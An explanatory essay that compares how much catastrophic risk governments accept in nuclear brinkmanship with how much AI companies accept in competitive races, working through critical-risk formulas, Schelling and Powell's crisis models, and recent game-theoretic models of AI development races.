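# How much catastrophic risk states accept under military threat and AI companies accept in market competition

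## The question and a common measure of accepted risk

Risk acceptance means taking an action while believing that it carries a given chance of disaster. Heads of government have done this with nuclear weapons, and heads of AI companies do it today with the models they train. A government in a military confrontation fears defeat by an enemy, while an AI company fears losing customers and investors to a competitor. People who work on AI policy disagree about which fear makes decision-makers accept more risk. The answer bears on whether governments should take control of the most advanced AI projects from private companies.

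In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it was installing in Cuba, and his government raised the alert level of US nuclear forces while he waited for a reply. The crisis is the usual example of brinkmanship, in which one side raises a shared risk of disaster to make the opponent give way first. The risk has to be high enough to frighten the opponent but "low enough to be acceptable to oneself", as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath write in *We Haven’t Got But One More Day* (2019). They argue that both sides lost control of the risk in Cuba.

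Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, and Anthropic continues to train models. His position resembles Kennedy's only in part. Kennedy needed the danger because it put pressure on the Soviet leadership, whereas the danger of an AI company's product is a side effect of developing it quickly and does not help the company in that way.

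In this comparison, "unsafe AI" means building or deploying a system whose alignment or reliability its owners know to be unproven. (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers and users intend.) The definition covers a company that releases a model after cutting its safety tests short and an army that fields a targeting system it has never tried under realistic conditions. It excludes a developer who had good evidence of safety but turned out to be wrong, because that developer did not knowingly take the risk. Most unsafe AI will never come near causing a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of nuclear war, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. These three harms differ in size, so comparing percentages alone hides the difference between a 10% chance of a nuclear war that leaves survivors and a 10% chance of extinction.

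### Two answers

One argument that states accept more risk than companies is that they have more to lose from defeat. A government that loses a war may lose its territory or cease to exist, while a company that loses its market can merge, shrink or close, and its managers can find other work. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. According to the post, if the first AGI could rapidly improve itself, the country that owned it might be able to make itself permanently secure and dictate terms to everyone else. Every other government would then have reason to fear coming second. Government control would create a race between countries with a history of distrust and sometimes war, which would probably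 be worse than the existing race between companies. The two bad outcomes are that someone hurriedly deploys a misaligned AGI or that a conflict accidentally escalates into nuclear war.

The nuclear record lends this some support, since governments built the arsenals and came close to using them. But no government lets a company keep nuclear weapons, so nobody knows what a company would do with them. The record is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between governments and companies than it first seems.

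The opposite answer rests on who would be harmed. An AI company keeps the profit it makes by being early, while nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be people with no stake in the company. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from an actor's speed that falls on others and that the actor leaves out of its calculations. A government, by contrast, answers at least in principle to many of the people who would suffer.

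*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* also contains parts of this second case. It argues that corporate incentives favour speed over caution, that governments tend to be more patient, and that having fewer projects gives fewer chances for a reckless release or malicious use. A race between governments also doesn't have to be hostile. Washington and Moscow worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies. The post tentatively concludes that government control may be the best of a bad set of options. It gives no evidence that governments are more patient, though much of its argument depends on that claim.

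The second answer does not seem to depend entirely on the externality, though some who hold it think it does. They argue that buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety and manufacturers compete to supply it, so competition by itself need not make anything more dangerous. On their view, AI safety would be a fairly ordinary problem if an AI disaster could kill only developers and their customers. But a close contest can push people into danger that falls entirely on themselves, as when athletes take harmful drugs to keep up with other athletes. A company can therefore have a reason for accepting risk that looks much like a state's.

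### Critical risk

Both answers fit into one small formula. A decision-maker can give way and receive an outcome worth L. Or it can go ahead, which leads either to success, worth W, or to disaster, worth D. If the probability of disaster is p, going ahead is worth on average

(1 − p) × W + p × D

and the decision-maker prefers it as long as this sum is larger than L. Solving for p gives the condition

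p < (W − L) / (W − D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which the decision-maker would still rather go ahead than give way. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, derives the same fraction for a nuclear crisis and calls it a state's resolve, the largest risk of a nuclear strike that the state would run to prevail. He writes the two bad outcomes as losses, s for submitting and d for disaster, so his fraction is (w + s)/(w + d). For fuller discussions of resolve, he cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's book *Conflict among Nations* (1977) and his own article *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), which incorporates resolve and critical risk into a formal model of bargaining under mutual assured destruction.

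Some invented numbers show how the fraction behaves.

| Situation | W | L | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | −900 | 100/1000 = 10% |
| Defeat is much worse | 100 | −400 | −900 | 500/1000 = 50% |
| The actor counts only a ninth of the disaster | 100 | 0 | −100 | 100/200 = 50% |

The risk a decision-maker will accept depends only on the distances between the three values. At the starting point, disaster is nine times as far below giving way as success is above it, so the decision-maker will accept at most one chance of disaster for every nine of success. If the value of giving way falls to −400, disaster is as bad as before, but giving way is a much less attractive alternative to risking it. If the decision-maker counts only −100 of the disaster, the value of giving way is unchanged and the disaster weighs less in the decision, though the actual harm would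 be the same.

Fear of defeat and a disaster borne by others can therefore both raise the accepted risk, and an observer who saw only the 50% could not tell which was the cause. Security guarantees or a treaty with the rival make giving way less dreadful, which lowers the accepted risk in the second row but not in the third. The third row calls for liability for damage, or a regulator with the power to stop a project, so that the actor has to take the harm to others into account.

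The two answers roughly assign the second row to states and the third to companies, but each motive can appear in both. A nuclear war also kills people in neutral countries, and a president may give their deaths little or no weight. A company whose founders believe that the winner will take everything may see second place as close to ruin. Human extinction would kill the chief executive too, so D cannot be small for him unless he cares little about his own life, but he may leave out the other eight billion people. An actor with both motives can accept more risk than either row shows. If L is −400 and D is −100, the actor prefers disaster to defeat and goes ahead whatever the odds.

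The name "critical risk" goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on American nuclear strategy. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied it to a different decision. Soviet leaders could launch an all-out attack or wait, and waiting exposed them to the chance that the United States would attack first. Their critical risk was the probability of an American attack at which they would be indifferent between attacking and waiting. Because waiting was the risky choice here, a high critical risk was reassuring. It meant that Soviet leaders would sit through an ambiguous radar warning without firing. Missiles on submarines raised it, because they would survive a Soviet first strike and so made such a strike less attractive. Unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe lowered it. They would add little to American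 retaliation after a well-planned Soviet attack, but they would make an American first strike far more damaging, so Soviet leaders would lose more if they waited and were attacked.

The same reversal may apply to AI. A developer that expects a careless rival to finish first sees both holding back and racing as gambles, and may judge racing the better one even if it fears the technology a good deal.

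The critical risk is generally higher than the risk anyone actually runs, because it assumes that success is certain if disaster does not happen. In a real crisis, holding out a little longer only somewhat raises the chance that the opponent will back down. In an example from Powell, each side thinks it equally likely that the other's resolve lies above or below 10%, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the exact figure means little. The same correction applies to a company. Suppose skipping a safety test gives it an even chance of finishing first, and second place is worth the same as giving way. The prize of 100 is then worth 50 on average, and the critical risk at the starting point falls from 10% to about 5%.

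The values are utilities, numbers chosen to reproduce a person's preferences among gambles, so an outsider has to guess them. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture by Ellsberg that RAND reprinted in 1968, stresses that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. A year after the lecture, Ellsberg wrote that his own framework was not a machine for giving answers and that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". That seems a fair description of the formula's use here. It shows which quantities someone would have to know before claiming that presidents are bolder than chief executives, but it cannot show that the claim is true.

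### Stated, accepted and attributable risk

People in this debate often conflate three kinds of percentages. Stated risk is the probability of disaster that a person gives in public or in private. In AI it is usually called p(doom), and it often comes without a date or a precisely defined event. Accepted risk is the probability of disaster that a decision-maker believes in when going ahead. Attributable risk is the part of the total risk that one actor's decision adds or removes, given what the others will do.

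Leaders may not say what they believe, since they may exaggerate a danger to win support for regulation or play it down to calm investors. Their conduct is better evidence, but it gives only a lower bound on critical risk. Someone who goes ahead believing the risk is 10% has a critical risk of at least 10%, but it could be 11% or 90%. If someone believed that going ahead carried a 25% chance of human extinction and that giving way carried none, going ahead would imply the astonishing judgment that extinction was at most three times as bad as success was good, both compared with giving way.

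But giving way usually still carries some risk when others are building the same thing. In the starting example, W is 100, L is 0 and D is −900. If rivals will cause the disaster with a probability of 20% even if this developer stops, stopping is worth −180 on average (a fifth of −900), and the critical risk rises from 10% to 28%. The developer will now accept a total risk of up to 28%, of which its own decision adds at most 8 percentage points. Its preferences have not changed, so someone who heard only the 28% would think it nearly three times as reckless as it is.

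In a confrontation between two states, total and attributable risk are similar, because either side can end most of the danger by backing down. Among several AI companies, each company's attributable risk can be much smaller than the total, and these attributable risks need not add up to it. If five companies are each about to build the same dangerous system, each can correctly say that its own decision adds almost no risk, because the others would build the system anyway, even though the total risk remains 28%.

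## Models of brinkmanship: why a state runs a risk of nuclear war

When two countries can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, launching nuclear missiles would be suicide, so neither government has much reason to believe the other's threat to launch. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* how a government can still use nuclear danger as pressure. A government that would never choose nuclear war may still choose to make one somewhat more likely, and its opponent can believe that it would do so.

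### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, because he would drown too. If he starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over whatever either of them wants, the other has a good reason to row. The rocking has to be really dangerous, and the outcome has to be partly out of the first person's control. If he says that he may or may not capsize the boat, as he sees fit, the choice is still his, and the other will guess that he won't do it.

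In a crisis between states, chance comes from the armed forces and the governments themselves. An alert makes commanders readier to fire, so a false alarm becomes more dangerous. Schelling thought that even a cool-headed government makes decisions imperfectly, since a hurried decision can depend on who is in the room and which studies they have finished. He therefore pictured the brink of war as a curved slope rather than a cliff edge. The slope gets steeper further down, and nobody standing on it knows exactly how likely they are to slip.

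A small risk is easier to impose than a large one. Schelling imagines a government that threatens an enemy with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, the government still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. Had it threatened certain war, it would have to either start a suicidal war or be exposed as a bluffer. He also imagines a government that exposes both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for every week the enemy refuses to comply. The total risk reaches nearly 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so the tactic suits only a government that expects the enemy to comply quickly.

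Compliance also has to remove most of the danger, as one of Schelling's small games shows. The enemy gains 1 if he defies the threat and nothing happens, loses 9 if he defies it and the threatener's dangerous action follows, and is safe if he complies. The threatener gains 1 from compliance, but he has fixed the chance of the dangerous action in advance and loses 9 if it happens, even after the enemy has complied. The enemy complies only if that chance is above 10%, but the threatener comes out ahead only if it is below 10%, so no probability satisfies both conditions. A threatener who cannot call off the danger once the enemy complies may therefore do better to make no threat at all.

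### Powell's contest of resolve

Robert Powell, whose formula for resolve supplied the critical risk, turned Schelling's idea into formal games. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* and the models that followed it, two states take turns bargaining. A state can quit, which ends the crisis in its rival's favour, or escalate, which adds some chance of disaster and gives the rival the same choice. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (Powell 2009), a chapter first published in a 1990 book, describes states competing by taking risks until one finds the risk too high and withdraws. Each state knows its own resolve but can only guess its rival's.

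In a three-step example with invented numbers, prevailing is worth 100 to a state, giving way is worth 0 and disaster is worth −900, so the state's critical risk is 10%. The state believes its rival has a 40% chance of backing down after each step. The last column of the table gives the average value of taking a step and then quitting if the rival has not backed down.

| Step | Added chance of disaster | Cumulative risk | Chance of the rival yielding that would justify the step | Value of the step at 40% |
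|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 9% | +31 |
| 2 | 3% | 4.0% | 28% | +12 |
| 3 | 6% | 9.7% | 57% | −16 |

The state takes two steps and then quits. Its critical risk is 10%, but it accepts a cumulative risk of only 4% because a third step would give it only a 40% chance of winning. If the payoff from giving way is instead −400, the state does better to take the third step and quit afterwards, which has an average payoff of about −242. The cumulative risk then rises to 9.7%, although the state's beliefs about its rival and its fear of nuclear war are the same in both cases.

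Holding the 40% constant is artificial, because in Powell's models a rival that refuses to back down reveals that it is tougher than it seemed. If the state cut its estimate to 25% after the first refusal, it would not take the second step.

In the 2003 version of the model, Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which states bid amounts of risk. The state willing to run the higher risk wins, but both states run the risk at which the loser dropped out. A state that knows it will be outbid has no reason to bid, because it would run a risk and still lose. Powell concludes that crises come from uncertainty about which state would hold out longer. No crisis occurs when both states know which of them is more resolute, even if neither knows the other's exact limit. In the model, a state that others believe to be tough can press harder, and its rival gives up sooner.

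In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) found that the more resolute state may lose, and that a state can even become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows. In his 2003 model, by contrast, more resolve always makes a state hold out longer. But in both models, the winner may not be the state that was more willing to risk war.

Making a disaster less harmful can also make it more likely. Powell applied the 2003 model to an American missile shield. A shield would reduce the average harm to the United States if events ran out of control, so American resolve would rise and the United States would press its interests harder. Unless the shield was extremely effective, the risk of nuclear weapons striking American soil would go up. The government would choose to run more risk even if it knew exactly how well the shield worked.

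### Military strength and the length of a war

Military strength plays almost no part in these early models, although generals usually have plans that would both improve their chances and frighten the enemy. In Powell's later article *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), the challenger also chooses how much force to use. More force makes it stronger but raises the risk of escalation. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. When extra force adds a great deal of nuclear risk, the model predicts fewer conflicts at high levels of violence but more at lower levels, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

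Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, gets a different result by tying nuclear risk to the length of the fighting. In his model a conventional war can end at any moment in victory, defeat or a nuclear exchange. If p is the defender's chance of winning, n is the rate at which accidents and misjudgments turn the war nuclear, and α sets how quickly wars end conventionally, the probability of a nuclear exchange is

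n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

With n at 0.4 and α at 1, evenly matched armies (p = 0.5) face a 9.1% risk of nuclear war. The risk falls to 3.5% if the defender has a 90% chance of winning, because the war ends sooner. A government that fears escalation may therefore send overwhelming force. Schram interprets the Soviet suppression of the 1956 Hungarian uprising this way, but thinks Powell's account fits the restraint in the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. His result depends on the assumption that using greater force does not itself provoke nuclear escalation, and he leaves the case where it does to later research.

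Restraint and a massive attack can both come from a wish to avoid nuclear war, so the amount of force a government uses is a poor measure of the risk it accepts. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat of limited conventional success can work against a nuclear-armed opponent if the challenger has an option that would achieve its military aim without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. On that view, a government relies less on chance than Schelling's theory suggests, and some apparent brinkmanship is an attempt to win without crossing those thresholds.

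### Why expected defeat raises the accepted risk

The side in danger of losing has more reason to create a shared risk, as Schelling argued about limited wars. If local resistance is unlikely to stop an advance, the defender can still make the advance more dangerous for everyone. He thought the threat of a limited war could be potent even when few expected the defender to win it. Expected defeat also raises the risk a state accepts through two other mechanisms, which don't involve trying to frighten the opponent.

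One model is gambling for resurrection, in which a leader who will lose power if he accepts defeat prefers to gamble on an unlikely victory. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) treats this as a problem between citizens and a leader who knows more than they do about a foreign intervention. Citizens cannot easily tell whether a failed intervention was reckless or unlucky, so they may punish the leader either way. The prospect of punishment discourages adventurous leaders from starting wars, but it also leaves a leader who is already losing with little reason to stop.

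Suppose the country would lose 100 by settling and the leader would lose office. If they fight on, there is a 20% chance of a victory that gains the country 50 and an 80% chance of a defeat that loses it 300. The country loses 230 on average by fighting on, more than twice what it would lose by settling. But the leader loses office after either a settlement or a defeat, so if he cares only about his office, he loses nothing by taking the 20% chance of victory. Giving way is as bad for him as disaster, so his critical risk is 100%.

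Nuclear war threatens the leader too, which changes the calculation. If keeping office is worth 100 to him, losing it 0 and nuclear war −900, his critical risk is back at 10%. The mechanism is therefore a better explanation of why leaders prolong ordinary wars than of why they risk nuclear war. It explains nuclear risk better when a leader expects defeat to end in his execution. If defeat is worth −800 to him, he would accept up to a 90% chance of nuclear war.

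The other mechanism is preventive action by a state that expects to weaken. Historians often cite this motive, but Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), objected that loose references to it explain little. War harms both sides, so they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The rising state could in principle offer the declining one concessions in return for not attacking. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that such a deal is difficult because the rising state can promise generous terms but will have no reason to honour them once it is stronger.

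Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. A war now would give the declining state an 80% chance of taking everything in both periods and would cost it 20, so fighting is worth 140 to it. By the second period, its chance of winning a war will have dropped to 20%. A war then would cost it 10, so the rising state would have to concede only 10 to keep the peace. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to the declining state, even if the rising state hands over everything in the first period. The rising state could make peace better than war by also promising more than 40 in the second period, but the declining state has no reason to believe that promise. If the declining state's later chance of winning were 60% instead, the rising state would have to concede 50 in the second period, and peace could be worth up to 150.

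The declining state may accept a nuclear risk for the same reason. If nuclear disaster is worth −900 to it, it will fight as long as the chance of disaster is below about 3%. That threshold rises to 42% if the rising state will be able to destroy it later, which lowers the value of the second period from 10 to −400. Fear of being destroyed can be rational even if the rising state does not plan it now, because the rising state cannot guarantee what it will want when it is stronger.

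### What limits the risk

In brinkmanship proper, the parties raise the risk in steps, so each can stop before the next one. The opponent can end most of the danger by complying, and once either side yields, neither has a reason to continue. These features keep the risk well below what a leader might accept all at once. But a state can still take small steps that add up to more risk than it would accept in one decision. The state in the example would not accept a 10.5% risk at once, even for a certain victory, yet eleven steps of 1% each add up to that total. Each step is worth taking if the state believes its rival has a better than 9% chance of backing down next.

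The two mechanisms driven by defeat have weaker limits. A rival cannot easily offer a way out to a leader who is gambling to stay in office, because any settlement the rival would accept may bring him down. A preventive war also has no natural series of small steps, because its purpose is to act before the balance of power shifts. Arguments from the Cold War that military competition limits its own risks rely on cases that were not driven by defeat, so they apply poorly to a government that believes its position will soon be hopeless.

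### Do leaders control the risk?

The main objection to all these models is that leaders neither calculate such risks nor control them. Some of it rests on the mistaken belief that the theory requires leaders to be eager for risk. The political scientist Richard Betts called Schelling's strategy "risk-maximizing", and the historian Marc Trachtenberg took it to mean that statesmen would be eager to outbid each other in taking risks. The leaders they studied were plainly reluctant, which seemed to contradict the theory. Powell replies that the theory predicts this reluctance, because the states in his model hate each increase in risk and accept it only because they hate giving way even more. He adds that Trachtenberg's own findings on Cuba fit the model, since officials there accepted some risk of war and deliberately used it to influence Soviet choices.

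The complaint about calculation is harder to dismiss, although Schelling never claimed that anyone knew the probabilities. His basic mechanism requires only that leaders sense that some actions are more dangerous than others and weigh that danger against defeat. He also offered little evidence that events could run out of control. Powell credits later research on nuclear command systems and accidents, such as Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), with supplying much of it.

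The models handle a state's control over a crisis poorly. In Powell's simplest version, the danger grows by itself and a state decides only when to quit. Real governments can speed up or slow down a crisis, and their subordinates can do so without permission. Powell left a state's influence over the pace of a crisis to future work because including it would make the mathematics much harder.

These replies defend the claim that leaders trade danger for pressure, but not that they stop at the right point. Suppose the leader in the three-step example underestimates the danger of each step by a factor of three. He quits after two steps, thinking he has run a 4% risk of nuclear war, when the true figure is nearly 12%. If the crisis ends peacefully, he probably won't discover the mistake, because crises with a 12% risk of war usually end peacefully too.

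## Models of firms racing under a shared danger

The danger in a race to build AI is a by-product of competing on speed, unlike the danger in brinkmanship. Time and computing power spent on speed are unavailable for safety. Most formal work on such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. More care lowers both the chance of disaster and the team's chance of finishing first. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams. With these values, the formula for critical risk gives (1 − (1 − e)) / (1 − 0) = e. Two companies whose founders respect each other might have an e of 0.1, and two hostile governments an e of 0.9.

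### Racing towards an outcome with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the chance that AGI causes doom (their word for an existential catastrophe) rises. They also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway.

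A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, surviving without the prize 0, and doom −900, so the firm's critical risk is 10%. All firms are equally likely to win. One firm alone would create a 4% chance of doom, and each additional firm raises that chance.

| Firms racing | Chance of doom | Average value of AGI to the winner | Average value of racing | Value of standing aside while the others race |
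|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | +30 | −17 | −36 |
| 3 | 9% | +10 | −51 | −63 |
| 4 | 11% | −10 | −77 | −81 |
| 5 | 12% | −20 | −90 | −99 |

With two or three firms, a firm that knew it would win would want to reach AGI. With four, the chance of doom passes 10%, and even a certain winner would prefer that nobody reached it. But the fourth firm cannot choose that outcome. If it stays out, the other three still create a 9% risk, which gives it an expected loss of 81. Joining raises the risk by 2 percentage points, which adds 18 to that loss, but also gives the firm a chance of winning the prize, and that chance is worth about 22.

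Those 2 points also cost each of the other three firms 18, and they endanger everyone outside the industry. The fourth firm leaves this harm to others, the hazard externality, out of its calculation. Dziuda described the race in much the same way to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

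The critical market size also matters for limits on computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at that size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A government that restricted computing power in such a market could therefore raise the risk it wanted to reduce.

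*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more starkly, that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. The reasoning is easiest to see when disaster has the same probability p whoever deploys first. Let W and L be the payoffs from winning and losing if there is no disaster, and D the payoff if there is one. Winning is then worth (1 − p)W + pD and losing is worth (1 − p)L + pD. The difference is (1 − p)(W − L), which does not depend on D.

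This assumes that a firm's own restraint leaves p unchanged. In the four-firm example, leaving the race lowers the risk a little, so the size of the disaster affects the firm's choice. If the disaster were worth −1,200 instead of −900, the fourth firm would lose 24 from the extra risk and gain only 22 from its chance at the prize, so it would stay out.

### How much speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the danger each lab imposes on others from the contest for the prize. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on research into more capable models. Each lab also puts 5% of its compute into safety and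 uses the rest to serve customers.

The danger, which Gan interprets as misalignment, comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only add exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

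Gan measures the benefit of one more month of delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A lab accepts the delay only if this benefit exceeds a hurdle. With N labs and a monthly discount rate r, the hurdles are

- r under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab
- Nr when labs race but arriving early does not improve their odds of winning the prize
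- Nr + κ(N − 1)π when it does

Here κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The N in front of r reflects the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers all N labs but counts only its own loss, so it will wait an extra month only if that reduces the hazard by N times as much as it would require if it counted every lab's loss. The last term reflects the contest for the prize, in which a lab improves its odds only by worsening the others', so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this part of the race.

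Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level. The three hurdles are 0.25%, 0.75% and 8.3% a month.

| Case, with three labs | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
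| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. He reports the other figures himself.)

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger from its speed behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large.

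Gan assumed the model's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The contest's effect had to be large, because discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% a month needed to explain the labs' speed. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that racing carries a 75% risk. Its results are the 69 months, the 5.8% and the division between the two forces, all of which depend on the inputs.

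If the racing risk were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. The contest would then account for 69% of the gap if removed before the hazard externality and 20% if removed after it. The average is 44%, so the externality would account for more of the gap. If the racing risk were below about 12%, no value of κ would make the labs race at the speed Gan assumes.

The common rule in the table would also nearly halt capability research. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety would lower the racing risk only to 53.6%, because the labs would then put all their remaining compute into capability research. Combining that requirement with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%. A voluntary agreement on safety audits, such as the White House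 Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, does not change the labs' reasons for speed.

If one lab in Gan's model slows alone to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The lab's attributable risk is therefore 18 percentage points. A rule for every lab would reduce the risk much more, and most of the danger remains when only one lab slows, but the lab could not truthfully use the usual excuse that its own decision makes no difference.

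### When rivals slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research.

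A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow from top speed (1) to the pace of safety (g), each gives up (1 − g)α of growth but avoids (1 − g)β of damage from the other, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone avoids none of that damage, so it loses the full (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of continuing to race from the safety line. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the costs are 0.5 and 1.

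- With an effective hazard below 0.5, both firms race, and permanent joint restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between 0.5 and 1, joint racing and joint restraint are both equilibria. Both firms do better under restraint, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 1, a leading firm gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never does, so unconditional racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

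With the same danger and the same profits, the firms can therefore end up with different levels of risk, depending on what each expects the other to do. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start, but that difference is enough to make it race if it is sure its rival will.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger helps cooperation, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* it has no effect. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the leader's own speed determines how far capability gets ahead of safety, so the leader reduces its risk by slowing down. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about whether a rival would quickly take the leader's place.

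Secrecy makes joint restraint harder when the danger is moderate. A firm that can hide its progress until deployment builds a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. Restraint then survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. But knowing more about a rival does not always encourage restraint. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how competitors who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who discover that they are close may take more risk to get ahead.

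In all these models, a cautious firm risks letting a rival get ahead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add in *AI Safety and Competition* that a rival's launch can also provide information. In their model, each of two firms can deploy its AI now, which shows the market whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide later. The first to deploy gets a larger market share, and a firm pays for only part of the harm an unsafe product causes.

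Suppose deploying now loses a firm 4 on average, because possible liability outweighs early profits, while perfect tests would reveal by the next period whether the product is safe. The later market is worth 100, split evenly if both firms wait, but a firm that deploys first keeps 70. If both products are safe with a probability of 80%, deploying first gains 20 × 0.8 = 16 at a cost of 4. Each firm deploys whatever the other does, they split the market evenly after all, and both are 4 worse off than if they had waited. (The numbers are invented.)

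This rush is more likely when the firms use similar technology. If each product has an 80% chance of being safe, independently of the other, both are safe only 64% of the time. Deploying first then gains a firm 12.8, instead of the 16 it would gain if the products were either both safe or both unsafe, because being early helps less when the rival may have no product to sell.

Similar technology can also make firms wait. When private tests are poor and the two products share flaws, a rival's launch is the best available test, so each firm would like the other to go first. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms move from deploying too early to deploying less than would maximise their joint profits, and finally to not deploying at all. In their model, firms can withdraw a product found to be unsafe before it does further harm, so the result applies better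 to harmful but recoverable accidents than to extinction or permanent loss of control, after which nobody could learn from the launch.

### When the racers are states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Replacing companies with governments in the model would probably change how bad losing is, how much of the disaster's harm each racer takes into account, and how strongly a small lead determines the outcome.

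Gan's formula can show how these interact. In his model a lab is left with nothing after a catastrophe, with B if it survives but loses the contest, and with 4B if it wins. The critical risk is therefore (4B − B) / 4B, or 75%, well above the 10% in the example with four firms. It is so high because a catastrophe costs the lab only its own business. (That Gan's racing labs also face a catastrophe probability of 75% is a coincidence.)

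A government that counted its citizens' lives would put a much higher value on surviving a lost race. The table applies Gan's formula and discount rate to two racers. For governments, it uses the invented values used earlier for critical risk, which are 100 for success, −900 for disaster and either 0 or −400 for defeat.

| Two racers | Critical risk | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds of winning | Hurdle for one more month of delay |
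|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with Gan's values | 75% | × 2.5 | 5.0% |
| Governments, mild defeat | 10% | × 2.5 | 0.9% |
| Governments, severe defeat | 50% | × 2.5 | 3.0% |
| Governments, severe defeat and a more decisive lead | 50% | × 6 | 5.5% |

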